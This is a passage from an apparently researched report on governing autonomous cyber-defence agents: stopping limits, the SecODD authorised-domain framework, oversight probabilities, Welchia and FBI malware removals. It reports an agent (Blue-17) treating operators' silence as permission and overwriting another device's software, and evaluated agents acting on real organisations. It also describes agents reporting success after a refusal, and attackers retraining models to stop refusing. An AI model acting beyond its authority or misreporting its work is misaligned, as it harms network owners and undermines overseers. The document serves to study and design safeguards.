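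Leaving every response to people does not help either if they face a thousand false alarms a day. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react.

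## When should an agent stop, and how can that limit be written down?

One stopping limit is a cap on how many machines an agent may isolate. The cap works even if the agent doesn't realise it is making a mistake, which is useful when an attacker has deceived it. Other limits rely on the agent's judgement, or on a person who may be asleep when needed.

For *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) interviewed experts inside and outside government about what defensive agents would need before anyone could trust them on a live network. One requirement was that operators can redirect or terminate the agent. The researchers also wanted policymakers to set authorisation thresholds, so that an agent would have to be more capable and trustworthy before it could make riskier decisions. They suggested the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars as a model.

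### Six kinds of stopping limit

The limits below could all apply to the accounts laptop that seems to be sending files to a stranger.

| Kind of limit | A rule for the laptop | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | Stop once the laptop no longer contacts the unfamiliar server | The thief has switched to another server |
| Confidence too low | Leave the laptop connected unless the chance of an attack is above 4% | An attacker has planted misleading evidence |
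| Action irreversible | Ask a person before wiping the laptop | An action that someone can undo still does lasting harm |
| Scope exceeded | Act only on laptops in the accounts department | The list of laptops is out of date |
| Time expired | Stop after 30 minutes unless someone renews the permission | The attack lasts longer |
| Human order | Stop when the duty analyst gives the order | The order never arrives |

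A goal works as a limit only if the agent can reach it. An agent told to keep a network free of intruders never finishes, so its designers have to give it smaller goals, such as ending one suspicious connection.

Limits on scope and time are cruder than the confidence limit, which comes from the cost threshold for acting. But they are easier to enforce, because an ordinary program can check a list or a clock without determining whether an attack is under way.

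*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security operations centres that relies mainly on the limit for irreversible actions. Its designers class isolating an email or ending a live session as reversible, and wiping data or destroying a credential as irreversible. The agent may take reversible actions on its own, but a person must authorise irreversible ones. For each action it proposes, the agent also writes an undo script that an analyst can run with one click.

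Before it acts, the agent tests the command on a digital copy of the network to look for knock-on failures. The test might show that the command would isolate the only working DNS server, which translates website names into addresses. As with a planning agent's model, the test can't detect a dependency that is missing from the copy.

The NCSC said in August 2026 that AI agents need an emergency shutdown safeguard, according to CIR Magazine's article *NCSC*. A government-backed assessment the month before had found 19 instances in ten evaluation runs where agents took actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to attack an open-source software project. A defensive agent that left its test environment would need the same kind of safeguard, although the agents in the assessment were not defending a network.

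### When halting is the dangerous choice

Suppose the thief on the accounts laptop is real. The agent plans to isolate the laptop, remove the thief's program, cancel the stolen passwords and reconnect the laptop. If it stops before cancelling the passwords, the thief can sign in from another computer. If it stops before reconnecting the laptop, the thief is gone but nobody can run the payroll.

Stopping an agent during a repair carries a similar risk. An agent that updates a server may have to stop a service, replace a faulty program and start the service again. If the agent halts between those steps, the service stays down, perhaps with only half the new program in place.

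Designers can reduce this danger by checking the limits before a sequence starts and by giving the agent a safe way to finish or reverse each step. Databases already do this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Many defensive responses can't work like that, because an attacker may react as soon as the agent takes the first step.

Some halts are also hard to notice, as when a language model refuses a task but the agent still reports success. Campbell and colleagues point out that this problem mainly affects defenders, because attackers can choose models that don't refuse, or retrain one until it stops refusing. A defender should therefore treat a refusal as a failed step and have a person or another program check the machine.

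Handing the decision to a person can also take too long. Lohn and colleagues describe HermeticWiper, malware that struck Ukraine just before Russia's invasion in February 2022 and deleted software that computers need to start up. Security organisations recognised the threat immediately, and within hours engineers had analysed the code and published signatures for detecting it. But the attackers were already inside the networks, and HermeticWiper was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. If an agent had recognised the malware but waited for instructions, HermeticWiper might have disabled the computer before they arrived.

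*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and test software, divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the damage will be complete in five minutes and the review takes 15, the ratio is one third. A person then cannot approve each action in time, so the organisation must either let the agent act without approval or leave the action unautomated.

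#### When nobody can reach the agent

An agent on a military vehicle may have to make decisions without contact with its operators. Blue-17 treated its commanders' silence as permission and overwrote a neighbour's software. Under the opposite rule, operators would have to renew the agent's authority at regular intervals, and the agent would lose its powers if no renewal arrived, so a copy that nobody could find would eventually stop.

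But an enemy could then disarm the agent by jamming its communications. Kott also warns of faked messages. A forged renewal would keep a deceived agent running, while a forged halt would switch off a working defence. Cryptographic signatures make forgery harder but don't help against jamming.

A better rule is to remove some of the agent's powers, but not all of them, when it loses contact. The agent could still confine malware on its own computer, for example, but not delete software or act on another machine. Its remaining powers could expire when the mission was due to end. Under this rule, Blue-17 could have put Red-35 in the honeypot but could not have overwritten Blue-23.

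### Which of Stuxnet's limits held

The computers at Natanz had no outside connection, so Stuxnet's developers had to write its limits into the code. Haataja notes that the developers had servers for controlling the malware but could not send it an order to stop once it was running inside the plant.

Stuxnet's limit on targets worked. It spread to computers in other countries, but Haataja reports that it could not deliver its payload, the part that does the damage, outside Iran. The developers had detailed knowledge of the plant's hardware and software, and designed the payload to work only on matching systems. They also tested it so they could predict what it would do.

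Stuxnet's limits on spread did not contain it. Researchers who analysed the code found that an infected USB stick would pass Stuxnet to at most three computers. But each stick had its own counter, and nothing capped the total. If every newly infected computer infected one more stick, the tenth round alone could reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049, computers. Stuxnet could also spread over local networks, where the USB counter had no effect.

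The researchers also found that Stuxnet was supposed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. Even if every copy stopped then, the date was too late to contain the malware, which security researchers had discovered in 2010. An end date also depends on the infected computer's clock, which may be wrong.

The target check was probably the most reliable because it was so specific. A program can compare a machine's configuration with a list without understanding why the machine matters. Haataja contrasts this with an imaginary "AI Stuxnet", which would receive only the goal of disrupting the centrifuges and work out the steps itself. Its developers would be less able to predict its behaviour, and it would be more likely to have unintended effects. They could still put a fixed target check around the part that learns, but the check would be useful only if the AI could not change or avoid it.

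#### Limits in time and space

Haataja recommends that states use autonomous cyber capabilities responsibly where the law is uncertain, and suggests limiting them in time and space. A time limit might make the software erase itself after a certain period, while a spatial limit would restrict where it can spread and what it can affect.

Self-erasure suits an offensive program better than a defensive one. A defensive agent that erased itself would leave its computer unprotected and might destroy the record of what it had done. It would usually be better to let the agent's authority to act expire while the agent continues to watch and send alerts.

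Limits on where an agent may act are also harder to define on a network than on a map. An operator could list the machines the agent may act on, but an address may later belong to someone else, and a cloud service can move a customer's work to another country. The agent should therefore confirm a machine's identity immediately before acting, rather than rely on an old list.

### Keeping the limit outside the model

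An operator can write "never isolate a server" in a language model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC's interim advice is "do not rely on prompting alone". The NCSC advises organisations to add technical and operational controls, and always to run agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what they can reach. For higher-risk uses, it also recommends human oversight, real-time monitoring and named people responsible for the agent.

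*PocketAgents* (2026) shows how a technical control can work. A language model investigates an alert and must finish with a report in a fixed format. The model cannot directly change the network. A separate program checks the report and takes a defensive action only if the report is valid.

Its developers ran 18 trials with agents meant to stop malware from contacting its controller or stealing data. The program accepted 13 reports and blocked the connections. It rejected four others because they did not fit the required format. In the remaining trial, the agent validly decided to take no action.

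The 18 trials show that the control could stop a model's proposal from taking effect, but they are too few to estimate how reliable such agents would be. The program rejected more than a fifth of the reports, and a rejected report may leave an attack running unless the agent tries again or a person takes over. The format check also can't guarantee that the agent has chosen the right connection to block, because a mistaken report can be well formed.

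Permissions are a further safeguard. An agent cannot delete backups through an account that lacks permission to delete them, even if it has been deceived or is highly confident that it should. Someone still has to decide which permissions the account should have.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) recommends bounded autonomy and explicit thresholds for bringing in a person. To apply these principles, an operator needs to turn them into rules about particular machines and actions. SecODD, the framework that adapts rules for self-driving cars, is a detailed attempt to do this.

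### SecODD: writing down the authorised domain

Kang and colleagues define the authorised domain as a set of permitted combinations:

authorised domain ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A stands for asset types, T for time periods, D for data sensitivity levels and P for possible responses. The symbol × means every combination of one item from each list, and ⊆ means that the authorised domain contains only some of those combinations.

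Four types of asset, four periods, three levels of sensitivity and seven responses give 4 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 336 combinations, and the organisation decides which to allow. During working hours, it might let an agent isolate a test laptop that holds public data, but not the accounts laptop, which holds everyone's salaries. A single rule on whether the agent may isolate machines would therefore be too general.

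Kang and colleagues give this example of a company's choices:

| Part of the domain | Allowed | Forbidden without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live services; test identities | Accounts that control live systems; services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and periods when staff may not make changes |
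| Data | Public, internal and less sensitive data | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one machine | Cancel credentials across the organisation; change rules that affect several customers |

These rules would prevent many harmful mistakes, but they also exclude the systems that most need protection. The framework therefore allows exceptions. For example, it could temporarily allow the agent to isolate a live server if there is both a strong sign of ransomware and a recent attestation. An attestation is evidence, usually signed, that a system is in a known state.

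#### Four control states

The domain determines where and when an agent may act. A separate set of control states determines how much freedom it has:

| State | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | Prepare a playbook and wait for an analyst |
| s₁, reversible automated | Act alone if someone can undo the action within a set time | Isolate a machine for a few minutes |
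| s₂, high-impact automated | Take actions that someone authorised beforehand, with a compulsory review afterwards | Freeze a service account on a critical system |
| s₃, halt | Nothing beyond a minimum of low-risk functions | Remain suspended after an operator's order |

A service account is an account that a program, rather than a person, uses to sign in. Freezing it can stop every program that depends on it.

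Alarms, overrides and failed updates can move the agent from one state to another. Kang and colleagues require two independent ways to halt the agent, and they want halting to reduce its powers without giving an attacker a new way in. If a rollback fails in rehearsal or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until the organisation has tested it again.

The advisory state is a sensible fallback in an office with an analyst on duty. A vehicle that has lost contact has nobody to advise, so an advisory agent provides no defence there. SecODD was designed for security operations centres, so a military designer would need a different fallback.

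#### The chance that someone can intervene

Many organisations say that a person can override their agents. Kang and colleagues turn that claim into a number:

P_int = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within the deadline

An organisation could estimate P_int, the probability that a qualified person stops the agent within a set time, from records of how quickly people respond, whether the override channels work and whether someone is on call. Suppose it holds 200 drills, and a qualified person stops the agent within five minutes in 180 of them. P_int is then 180/200, or 0.9. It may be much lower at three in the morning, so the definition lets P_int vary with the time and the control state.

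The result also depends on the deadline. If only 60 of those overrides came within one minute, a one-minute deadline would give a P_int of 0.3. An organisation could improve its figure by choosing a longer deadline, without anyone responding faster, so the deadline should depend on how quickly the action does serious harm. P_int also measures only whether someone can intervene in time, so it does not show whether an analyst overrode a correct response or approved a mistaken one.

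#### Seven conditions

Kang and colleagues group their safeguards into what they call a Mitigation Safe Harbor. In law, a safe harbour usually protects people who meet certain conditions. This one gives no automatic immunity, but it provides evidence of whether an organisation took proper care. The seven conditions are:

1. **A declared domain.** The organisation keeps a dated or numbered version of the authorised domain and a list of forbidden actions.
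2. **Human oversight.** Someone authorises high-impact actions beforehand, and a person can review them within the deadline.
3. **Independent evaluation.** Testers attack the agent, and the organisation tries it in shadow mode, where it proposes actions without carrying them out.
4. **Tamper-evident logs.** The records cover inputs, software versions, commands and overrides, and reveal any later alteration.
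5. **Prompt updates.** The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the supplier's deadline.
6. **Working overrides.** Staff rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule, using more than one channel.
7. **Incident reports.** The organisation reports to the responsible registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

An agent that only gives advice does not have to meet these conditions. One that takes reversible actions needs logs, overrides, rollbacks and a risk assessment. An agent with high-impact powers must meet all seven conditions, and its owner must also show the ability to pay for damage.

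Updating quickly could also cause problems, as CrowdStrike's update did, so the supplier's deadline should leave time to test an update on a few computers first.

### The mistaken ransomware isolation

Kang and colleagues try out SecODD on two invented incidents. In one, an agent in the reversible state mistakes the approved file migration for ransomware. It isolates the critical server, ends people's sessions and freezes a service account, and this interrupts a service that customers use.

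An auditor would then check four things:

- **Domain:** fail. The company had not included the migration in its description of the domain.
- **Evidence:** pass. At least 95% of the required records were available.
- **Human oversight:** pass. At least 95% of overrides came within the deadline.
- **Recovery:** pass. The company had rehearsed the rollback.

The percentages are defaults that an operator can change. The auditor also looks at each organisation's role, authority, duties and evidence. Here the company had failed to tell the agent about the migration, and its supplier should have tested how well the detector worked when activity changed. Kang and colleagues also assign part of the gap to the infrastructure provider, which must provide reliable logs.

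They recommend requiring two independent signs of ransomware and returning the agent to the advisory state whenever it lacks information about planned changes. The agent would also lose its power to act alone after repeated false positives on the same type of critical system.

The failed domain check is less useful than it looks because the agent did not know, when it acted, that a migration was under way. An auditor can discover this only afterwards. A rule against acting during migrations can stop an agent only if the agent receives an up-to-date list of them. Without that list, the rule only helps to assign blame later. The recommended return to the advisory state is more useful because it requires the agent to stop when information is missing.

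#### The accountability score

SecODD also includes a score, L, for how strongly the evidence points to the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the domain, otherwise 0)
 + β × (1 − P_int)
 + γ × (1 if the organisation broke a safe-harbour condition, otherwise 0)

The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. Kang and colleagues give no values, so suppose that they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mistaken isolation was outside the domain. Suppose also that P_int was 0.9 and that the company had met all seven conditions. The score is then:

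L = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.53

Most of the score comes from acting outside the domain, and only 0.03 comes from the chance that nobody would intervene in time. An investigator would therefore start by asking how the company defined the domain and why the agent had no information about the migration.

The score does not measure harm. Under the same assumptions, isolating an unused test machine outside the domain and shutting down a hospital's main server would both score 0.53. Kang and colleagues say that L is a way to organise an investigation, not to calculate damages. Even for that purpose, two organisations could compare their scores only if they used the same weights and deadlines.

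### The mass lockout

In the other invented incident, clocks drift apart after maintenance, login codes fail, and an agent responds by locking everyone out. Someone has wrongly given the agent the power to cancel credentials across the whole organisation without approval.

The agent is in the high-impact state, but its authorised domain does not cover clock problems caused by maintenance. Nobody had given it a signal that maintenance was under way or tested it under such conditions. It had no cap on how many accounts it could affect. It also alerted a person only after cancelling the credentials, so it fails the human oversight check as well as the domain check. Both failures raise L, and the agent loses its authority to take high-impact actions.

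Kang and colleagues would remove organisation-wide cancellation from the agent's normal powers. Any high-impact action on accounts would need approval from both a security supervisor and the person responsible for identity systems. If the agent detected a clock problem or a maintenance signal, it would have to move to the advisory state or halt.

In the meantime, the organisation could use narrower measures, such as slowing login attempts, blocking only the sources of suspicious attempts or asking people for extra proof of identity. The extra proof must not depend on the same faulty clocks, or it would lock people out again.

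The lockout also shows why two halt buttons may not be independent. If both require an ordinary staff login, the agent can disable both with one mistake. At least one should use an emergency account that the agent cannot cancel. SecODD lists records of emergency access as evidence, but an auditor should also check that this access works while every ordinary account is locked.

The proposed cap and double approval would limit the damage even if the agent made the same misjudgement again. They are more dependable than training the agent to recognise clock problems, because the next false alarm may have another cause.

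### An action can be both reversible and high-impact

Kang and colleagues don't follow their own definitions when they discuss the migration. They give freezing a service account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. Yet the agent that freezes one during the migration is supposedly limited to reversible actions.

The labelling mistake also affects the audit. High-impact actions need prior authorisation and a record of approval by two people, and neither appears in the description of the incident. If the company had no such record, the human oversight check should fail. If nobody had authorised the freeze beforehand, the company would also have broken the second safe-harbour condition. With the same weights and P_int, L would rise from 0.53 to 0.73.

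An action can be both reversible and high-impact if it does a lot of harm before someone undoes it. For example, an administrator may be able to unfreeze a service account in seconds, but a hospital could already have lost access to its records. An agent allowed to take every reversible action could therefore do serious harm without breaking its rules.

*SENTINEL-RL* has a similar weakness if it relies only on dividing actions into reversible and irreversible ones. Ending a session is reversible in that the user can sign in again, but they may lose an hour's unsaved work. Trying the action on a digital copy could reveal some of these effects, but probably not the loss of unsaved work.

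*Builder, Defender, Breaker* handles this better by assessing consequence and reversibility separately. It treats reversibility as the most important property because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". That is a good reason to prefer actions that people can undo, but even those may do too much harm. The paper's other three criteria are how urgent the action is, whether something independent of the agent can check it, and whether an attacker can influence the agent's information.

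#### Knack and Burke's boundary

Anna Knack and Ant Burke addressed the same problem in a 2024 briefing paper for the Alan Turing Institute, *Autonomous Cyber Defence: Authorised bounds for autonomous agents*. As Lazer and colleagues summarise it, Knack and Burke found that agents can detect and contain threats quickly, but need explicit limits on their authority to take irreversible actions. Operators also need a shared vocabulary, logs that others can audit, and clear procedures for passing a decision to a person.

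Both approaches would require a person to authorise the most serious actions, but they define those actions differently. A boundary around irreversible actions would stop an agent from wiping a server without permission, but might let it freeze the service account. SecODD's high-impact category should cover the freeze if the operator classifies it correctly. Knack and Burke's call for a shared vocabulary is relevant here because SecODD puts the same action in two categories.

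An operator could combine the two boundaries by requiring authorisation for any action that is irreversible or high-impact. They would have to classify each action together with its target, since freezing an unused test account matters far less than freezing one that runs a hospital's records system.

#### An exception that the attacker can trigger

A more serious difficulty is that SecODD's exceptions can allow the agent to isolate a live server that is normally outside its domain if there is a strong sign of ransomware. In the migration, that sign was the false positive. If the company had adopted this exception and had a recent attestation, the auditor might have found the mistaken isolation to be within the domain.

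An attacker could also exploit the exception by imitating ransomware. The attestation might not help, because a healthy system can produce a valid attestation while an intruder uses a stolen account to rename its files. An exception should therefore require at least one piece of evidence that is hard to fake. It should also expire quickly and have its own cap on how many machines the agent may isolate.

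#### What SecODD has yet to measure

Kang and colleagues present their work as an analysis of scenarios. The server passes the recovery check, for example, because they assume the company had rehearsed its rollback. They did not run a real agent or time a real override. The incidents therefore show how an auditor could apply the framework, but not whether it would prevent failures or how often it would stop a correct response.

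*PocketAgents* tested a much narrower limit, but its 18 trials produced counts of accepted, rejected and withheld actions. SecODD needs comparable evidence for its domain and control states. Kang and colleagues say that organisations in each sector would have to set the weights and thresholds using results from shadow mode, override drills and incident reports.

The chance that someone can override the agent in time may be the easiest part to measure. A company could spend a month running drills at random hours, including nights and weekends, and timing how long a qualified person takes to stop the agent. It should run some of the drills with the normal login system switched off.

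## May an agent act on a machine it believes is compromised?

A compromised machine is one that an attacker can control or misuse. What an agent may do to it depends first on who owns it. An organisation can give its agent authority over its own laptops and servers. On a partner's or customer's machine, the agent may do only what the two organisations have agreed. The agent has no such agreement to rely on when the machine belongs to a stranger, even if that machine is attacking the organisation.

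### The defender's own machine

If the thief on the accounts laptop is real, the agent can watch the thief, isolate the laptop, remove the thief's program, or rebuild the laptop from a clean copy.

| Response | Evidence | Service | Warning to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Survives, and more accumulates | Continues, but so does the attack | Little, if the watching is well hidden |
| Isolate | Mostly survives if the laptop stays switched on | The user loses the network | The thief's connection drops |
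| Clean | Some traces go with the program | A short interruption | The program stops answering |
| Rebuild | Everything goes unless someone copies it first | Hours of work stop, and recent files may be lost | The thief's connection drops |

Watching is most useful when the defender doesn't know how far the attack has spread. A thief who also controls a second machine will notice when the laptop disappears, and may hide or speed up. But watching also gives the thief more time to steal files.

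Kott and colleagues make the agent's response depend on urgency. If a military vehicle is parked at its base and the attack is unlikely to succeed, their agent plants a fake password file and waits to see whether the intruder opens it, which may help identify the attacker. If the vehicle is in combat and a system file has changed, the agent immediately restores the file from a backup.

An agent can also watch malware somewhere safer than the machine it infected. One prototype in the NATO blueprint examines a malicious program to find out what it is looking for, such as saved passwords for a file server. The prototype then builds a separate environment with a fake server and fake passwords, and restarts the malware there. The intruder may waste time on the decoy while the real machine returns to normal use.

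Neither watching nor cleaning is reliable. Kott and colleagues invented two short examples to show how an agent might record its experience. In both, the agent finds an unexpected file. In the first, it deletes the file but later detects traffic to the enemy's controller, so the malware was evidently still there. In the second, it leaves a booby-trapped password file for the intruder, then receives an alert from another device. The agent scores the first outcome at −0.09 and the second at −0.57, where higher is better. The scores are only illustrative, but they show how a decoy can turn out worse than an incomplete clean-up if the attack spreads in the meantime.

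Cleaning works only if the agent finds everything the intruder left behind. It can also break healthy software, so under the blueprint the agent checks which other programs depend on a suspicious one before uninstalling it. Rebuilding is more thorough but destroys evidence. For the accounts laptop, a sensible order would be to copy its memory, isolate it while it is still running, copy the disk and then rebuild it.

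The agent can limit the laptop's traffic instead of cutting it off completely. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, Nathaniel Evans describes restrictions by direction, destination and volume. The agent could block large uploads but still let the laptop receive the payroll data. This is a good compromise while the agent is unsure, though a thief can still do harm with small uploads.

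### When the machine's own reports are false

An agent outside the operating system is harder for malware to deceive, but it can still miss a successful attack. Kott and colleagues list what their agent would record as malware moves through the parked vehicle. When the malware tries to reach the radio system, the agent marks the radio as possibly compromised. When the attempt succeeds, the agent records "No information" and does not change its assessment of the radio.

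Attestation solves part of this problem. A protected chip measures the machine's software as it starts, and another computer can compare the measurements with the expected values. But the chip measures the software only at start-up, so it misses attacks on programs that are already running. Kott and colleagues say that agents need new methods for checking software while it runs.

They also consider judging a machine by its behaviour, using a reputation score that other agents update, which could reveal a change that the chip misses. But a patient intruder could behave normally until the score was high, so a good reputation is weak evidence that a recently attacked machine can be trusted.

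Another approach is to rebuild machines on a schedule, whether or not they seem compromised. The NATO blueprint describes a game-theory model called FlipIt, in which a defender and an attacker compete for one machine and neither can see who controls it without making a move. The defender moves by resetting the machine, and each reset lowers the defender's score.

A simplified version shows how often to do this. Let c be the hours of service lost in each rebuild, M the average number of hours between break-ins, and T the number of hours between rebuilds. An intruder who enters at a random moment stays for half the interval on average. If an hour under the intruder's control is as costly as an hour out of service, the average loss per hour is roughly

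c/T + T/(2M)

and the smallest loss comes at

T = √(2cM)

If a rebuild takes two hours and a break-in happens every 100 days (2,400 hours), the best interval between rebuilds is √9,600, or about 98 hours. The defender would rebuild the machine about every four days without waiting for an alarm. This approximation holds only when the rebuild time is much shorter than the time between break-ins, and it assumes that a rebuild always removes the intruder. Scheduled rebuilding suits a web server that stores nothing important better than a laptop full of someone's work.

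### When the agent itself is compromised

The attacker may control the agent as well as the machine. The NATO blueprint requires an agent to resist compromise and to warn other agents, a command centre or a person when its own security is under threat. The agent's controller can also request data that would help show whether the agent is trustworthy.

These requirements help only until the attacker takes full control, because a captured agent could withhold the warning and send reassuring data. The blueprint also doesn't explain how the agent would know when to give the required warning, since it leaves the agent's monitoring of its own security for later work. Evidence from a protected chip or other devices would be more reliable than the agent's own report.

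An agent that suspects it has been compromised should at least lose the power to take harmful actions, but it should keep sending alerts, which others should treat with caution. Someone else should decide when to restore its powers, because if the agent could restore them itself, an attacker who controlled it could restore them too.

Neighbouring agents may notice the problem first. In one scenario from Kott and colleagues, an agent that detects a compromised system opens a hidden channel to the healthy agents. They stop trusting data from that system, stop sending it sensitive information, check themselves for damage and agree on a plan for recovery. Most of these steps limit only what the healthy agents do, so if the suspicion is wrong, they would do less harm than wiping the machine.

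An attacker could exploit this system by making false accusations. One way is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many agents and outvotes the real ones. Kott and colleagues propose giving each agent a cryptographic identity and keeping its private keys in protected hardware. They also warn that if agents train together, a compromised one could corrupt what the others learn and make them all more vulnerable.

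Secure identities do not help if the attacker captures an agent that already has one. In the Blue-17 scenario, the software on Blue-23's device accepted a replacement agent because Blue-17 had authenticated itself correctly. An attacker in control of Blue-17 might have replaced healthy agents with malicious ones in the same way. Requiring consent from several devices would make this harder, unless the attacker had already compromised enough of them.

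On a battlefield, the enemy may also capture the device itself. De Lucia and colleagues propose splitting an agent's stored information into fragments spread across many devices, so that an enemy who captures a few cannot reconstruct it. Kott and colleagues propose that each agent share only what a joint plan requires. Both measures limit what the enemy learns, but splitting the information can make it harder for the owner to recover it when devices are lost.

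### A partner's or customer's machine

Suppose an intruder controls the server that receives files from the accounts laptop, and that server belongs to the company's payroll provider. The company's agent may have a password for sending payroll files to the server, but that doesn't give it permission to repair the server.

The agent can stop sending files, refuse connections from the server, cancel the firm's passwords on the company's network and alert the firm, all without entering the server. These steps may delay everyone's wages, but the company is entitled to take them because they affect only its own systems.

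Kott and colleagues describe a similar exchange between two military agents. Agent A discovers that a service is malicious and notices that Agent B runs the same one. A warns B and supplies the evidence, but B decides what to do. It can stop the service immediately, finish its current task first, stop the service only if A takes over some of B's work, or ignore the warning. Leaving the decision to B is even better when the agents belong to different companies, because B may know about customers and deadlines that A cannot see. If B wrongly ignores the warning, A can still cut the connection.

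A security monitoring firm may have its customers' permission to isolate their laptops at night. The contract should name the machines, the permitted responses and the person to call, and the agent should treat anything not listed as forbidden. An employee's own phone needs the same care. The employer can normally cancel the phone's access to company email, but wiping the phone would also destroy private photographs.

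### Welchia: repairing strangers' computers without asking

In August 2003, somebody tried to repair computers across the internet without their owners' permission. The Blaster worm (malware that spreads by itself) had begun infecting Windows computers on 11 August through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. A week later a second worm appeared, which security companies called Welchia or Nachi. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) described it as apparently "a misguided attempt to do good".

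Welchia entered through the same flaw as Blaster. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It could also enter through a second flaw, so patching the first did not necessarily keep it out.

Most of the harm came from the way Welchia looked for new targets. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) reports that each copy sent small messages to find active machines, and the combined traffic swamped company networks. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec said that the way the worm spread made it even more problematic, and that it was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Staff then had to remove it by hand from one desktop computer after another.

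CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that the worm disrupted Air Canada's reservation systems and that passengers in Vancouver had to check in manually. In Kentucky, it interfered with state computers handling vehicle registration, food stamps and child support. A state official said the worm did not destroy computers but could slow one down so much that the machine might as well have been switched off.

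#### The Navy's untested patch

The US Navy had good reason not to want Welchia's help, because its antivirus software had kept Blaster out and it was still testing Microsoft's patch after earlier patches had caused problems. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that Welchia then almost stopped web services on 50,000 Navy computers. *Navy command engages info warfare campaign* gives a higher figure, about two-thirds of some 100,000 computers, and says the clean-up took about two days.

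Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, said afterwards that he wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier. That is a reason to patch faster, but not to let a stranger install the patch. An outsider cannot tell whether a network's owner is testing a patch or has forgotten about it. Welchia's author could not tell either, and the worm harmed a Navy network that Blaster had not harmed.

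#### Visa checks at the State Department

Welchia also reached the US State Department in September. The department shut down the unclassified part of its network for nine hours, according to a CNN report that Smith forwarded to a security mailing list. The system that screened visa applicants stopped too. Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reported that the worm had temporarily crippled the screening system but had not damaged it. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* reported that the department attributed the interruption entirely to its own security precautions.

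If that explanation is right, the visa outage shows that isolating one's own machines can do harm. The department may still have been right, because a worm inside a system connected to law-enforcement databases could have done more harm. Officials issued no visas until they could check applicants again, which was slower but safer than issuing visas without checks.

#### The end date and the verdict

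According to Cisco Community, the Welchia worm deleted itself if it ran when the computer's clock had reached 1 January 2004. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines. The rest seemed to lose the worm when they restarted after the new year, and network traffic returned to normal.

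The end date therefore seems to have worked, although Van Dussen's figures are one operator's estimate. But the date came more than four months after the worm appeared, and the worst disruption happened in the first days. A limit on how many messages each copy could send would have helped sooner. Welchia also failed to eliminate its target, Blaster, which was still infecting computers a year later.

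In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) wrote that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. He cited a report that the msblast.d worm had made three-quarters of the Navy and Marine Corps network unusable.

Kott and colleagues argue that such criticisms do not apply to their agent, because it would copy itself only under explicit conditions and only between authorised, cooperating machines. That answers the objection about consent. They add that the agent is for military use, where the danger of doing nothing may outweigh the drawbacks. This is less convincing, because a military network was among Welchia's best-known victims. Even an authorised agent could overload a network if its copies all searched for malware at once.

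### Removals with a court's permission

US authorities have since removed malware from strangers' computers in a much more controlled way. Since 2016 a federal rule has allowed a judge to issue one warrant for remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The government must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but it does not need their consent. The FBI used such warrants in three operations that the Justice Department later announced:

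| Operation | Machines in the US | What the FBI did | What it left to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange email servers, 2021 | Hundreds | Copied and deleted web shells, small programs that let intruders control a server | Installing the missing patches and looking for other malware |
| KV botnet, announced in 2024 | Hundreds of routers | Deleted the malware and blocked its route back to its controllers | Replacing or securing old routers |
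| PlugX, announced in 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Sent a command that made the malware delete itself | Protecting the computers from new infections |

By the time the FBI acted in 2021, many owners had already removed the web shells from their servers. The FBI removed some of the rest by sending each server a command to delete one file, identified by its exact location. The command did not patch the server, so another intruder could still enter through the same flaw. That was a serious gap, but patching an unfamiliar email server is more likely to break it than deleting one file is.

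The KV botnet was a network of hijacked routers, mostly old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Chinese state hackers used it to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. The Justice Department said that the FBI had tested its method extensively on those types of router and that the method did not affect their normal functions. Owners could undo the blocking measures by restarting their routers. This made the measures safer for owners, but a restarted router was open to reinfection.

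To remove PlugX, the FBI used a delete command already built into the malware. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to send it. The FBI tested the command before using it and reported that it did not disrupt the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. The operation needed nine warrants, the last of which expired in January 2025.

Notice generally came after the removal. In 2021 the FBI planned to email owners whose contact details were public and to ask internet providers to pass the message to other owners. It also relied on providers to notify owners after the PlugX operation. Some owners probably never saw the message, and a cautious person might delete an unexpected email from the FBI as a likely scam.

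These operations avoided Welchia's worst mistakes. The FBI's commands did not spread from one victim to the next, and each performed a few actions that a judge had approved. But the owners had no chance to object beforehand, because a judge normally hears only the government's side when issuing a warrant. The assurances that the removals were safe come from the authorities that carried them out. Tests on a few configurations cannot cover every machine, and if the PlugX command had failed badly on one machine in a thousand, it would have damaged about four.

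### Harm to others, consent and the risk of damage

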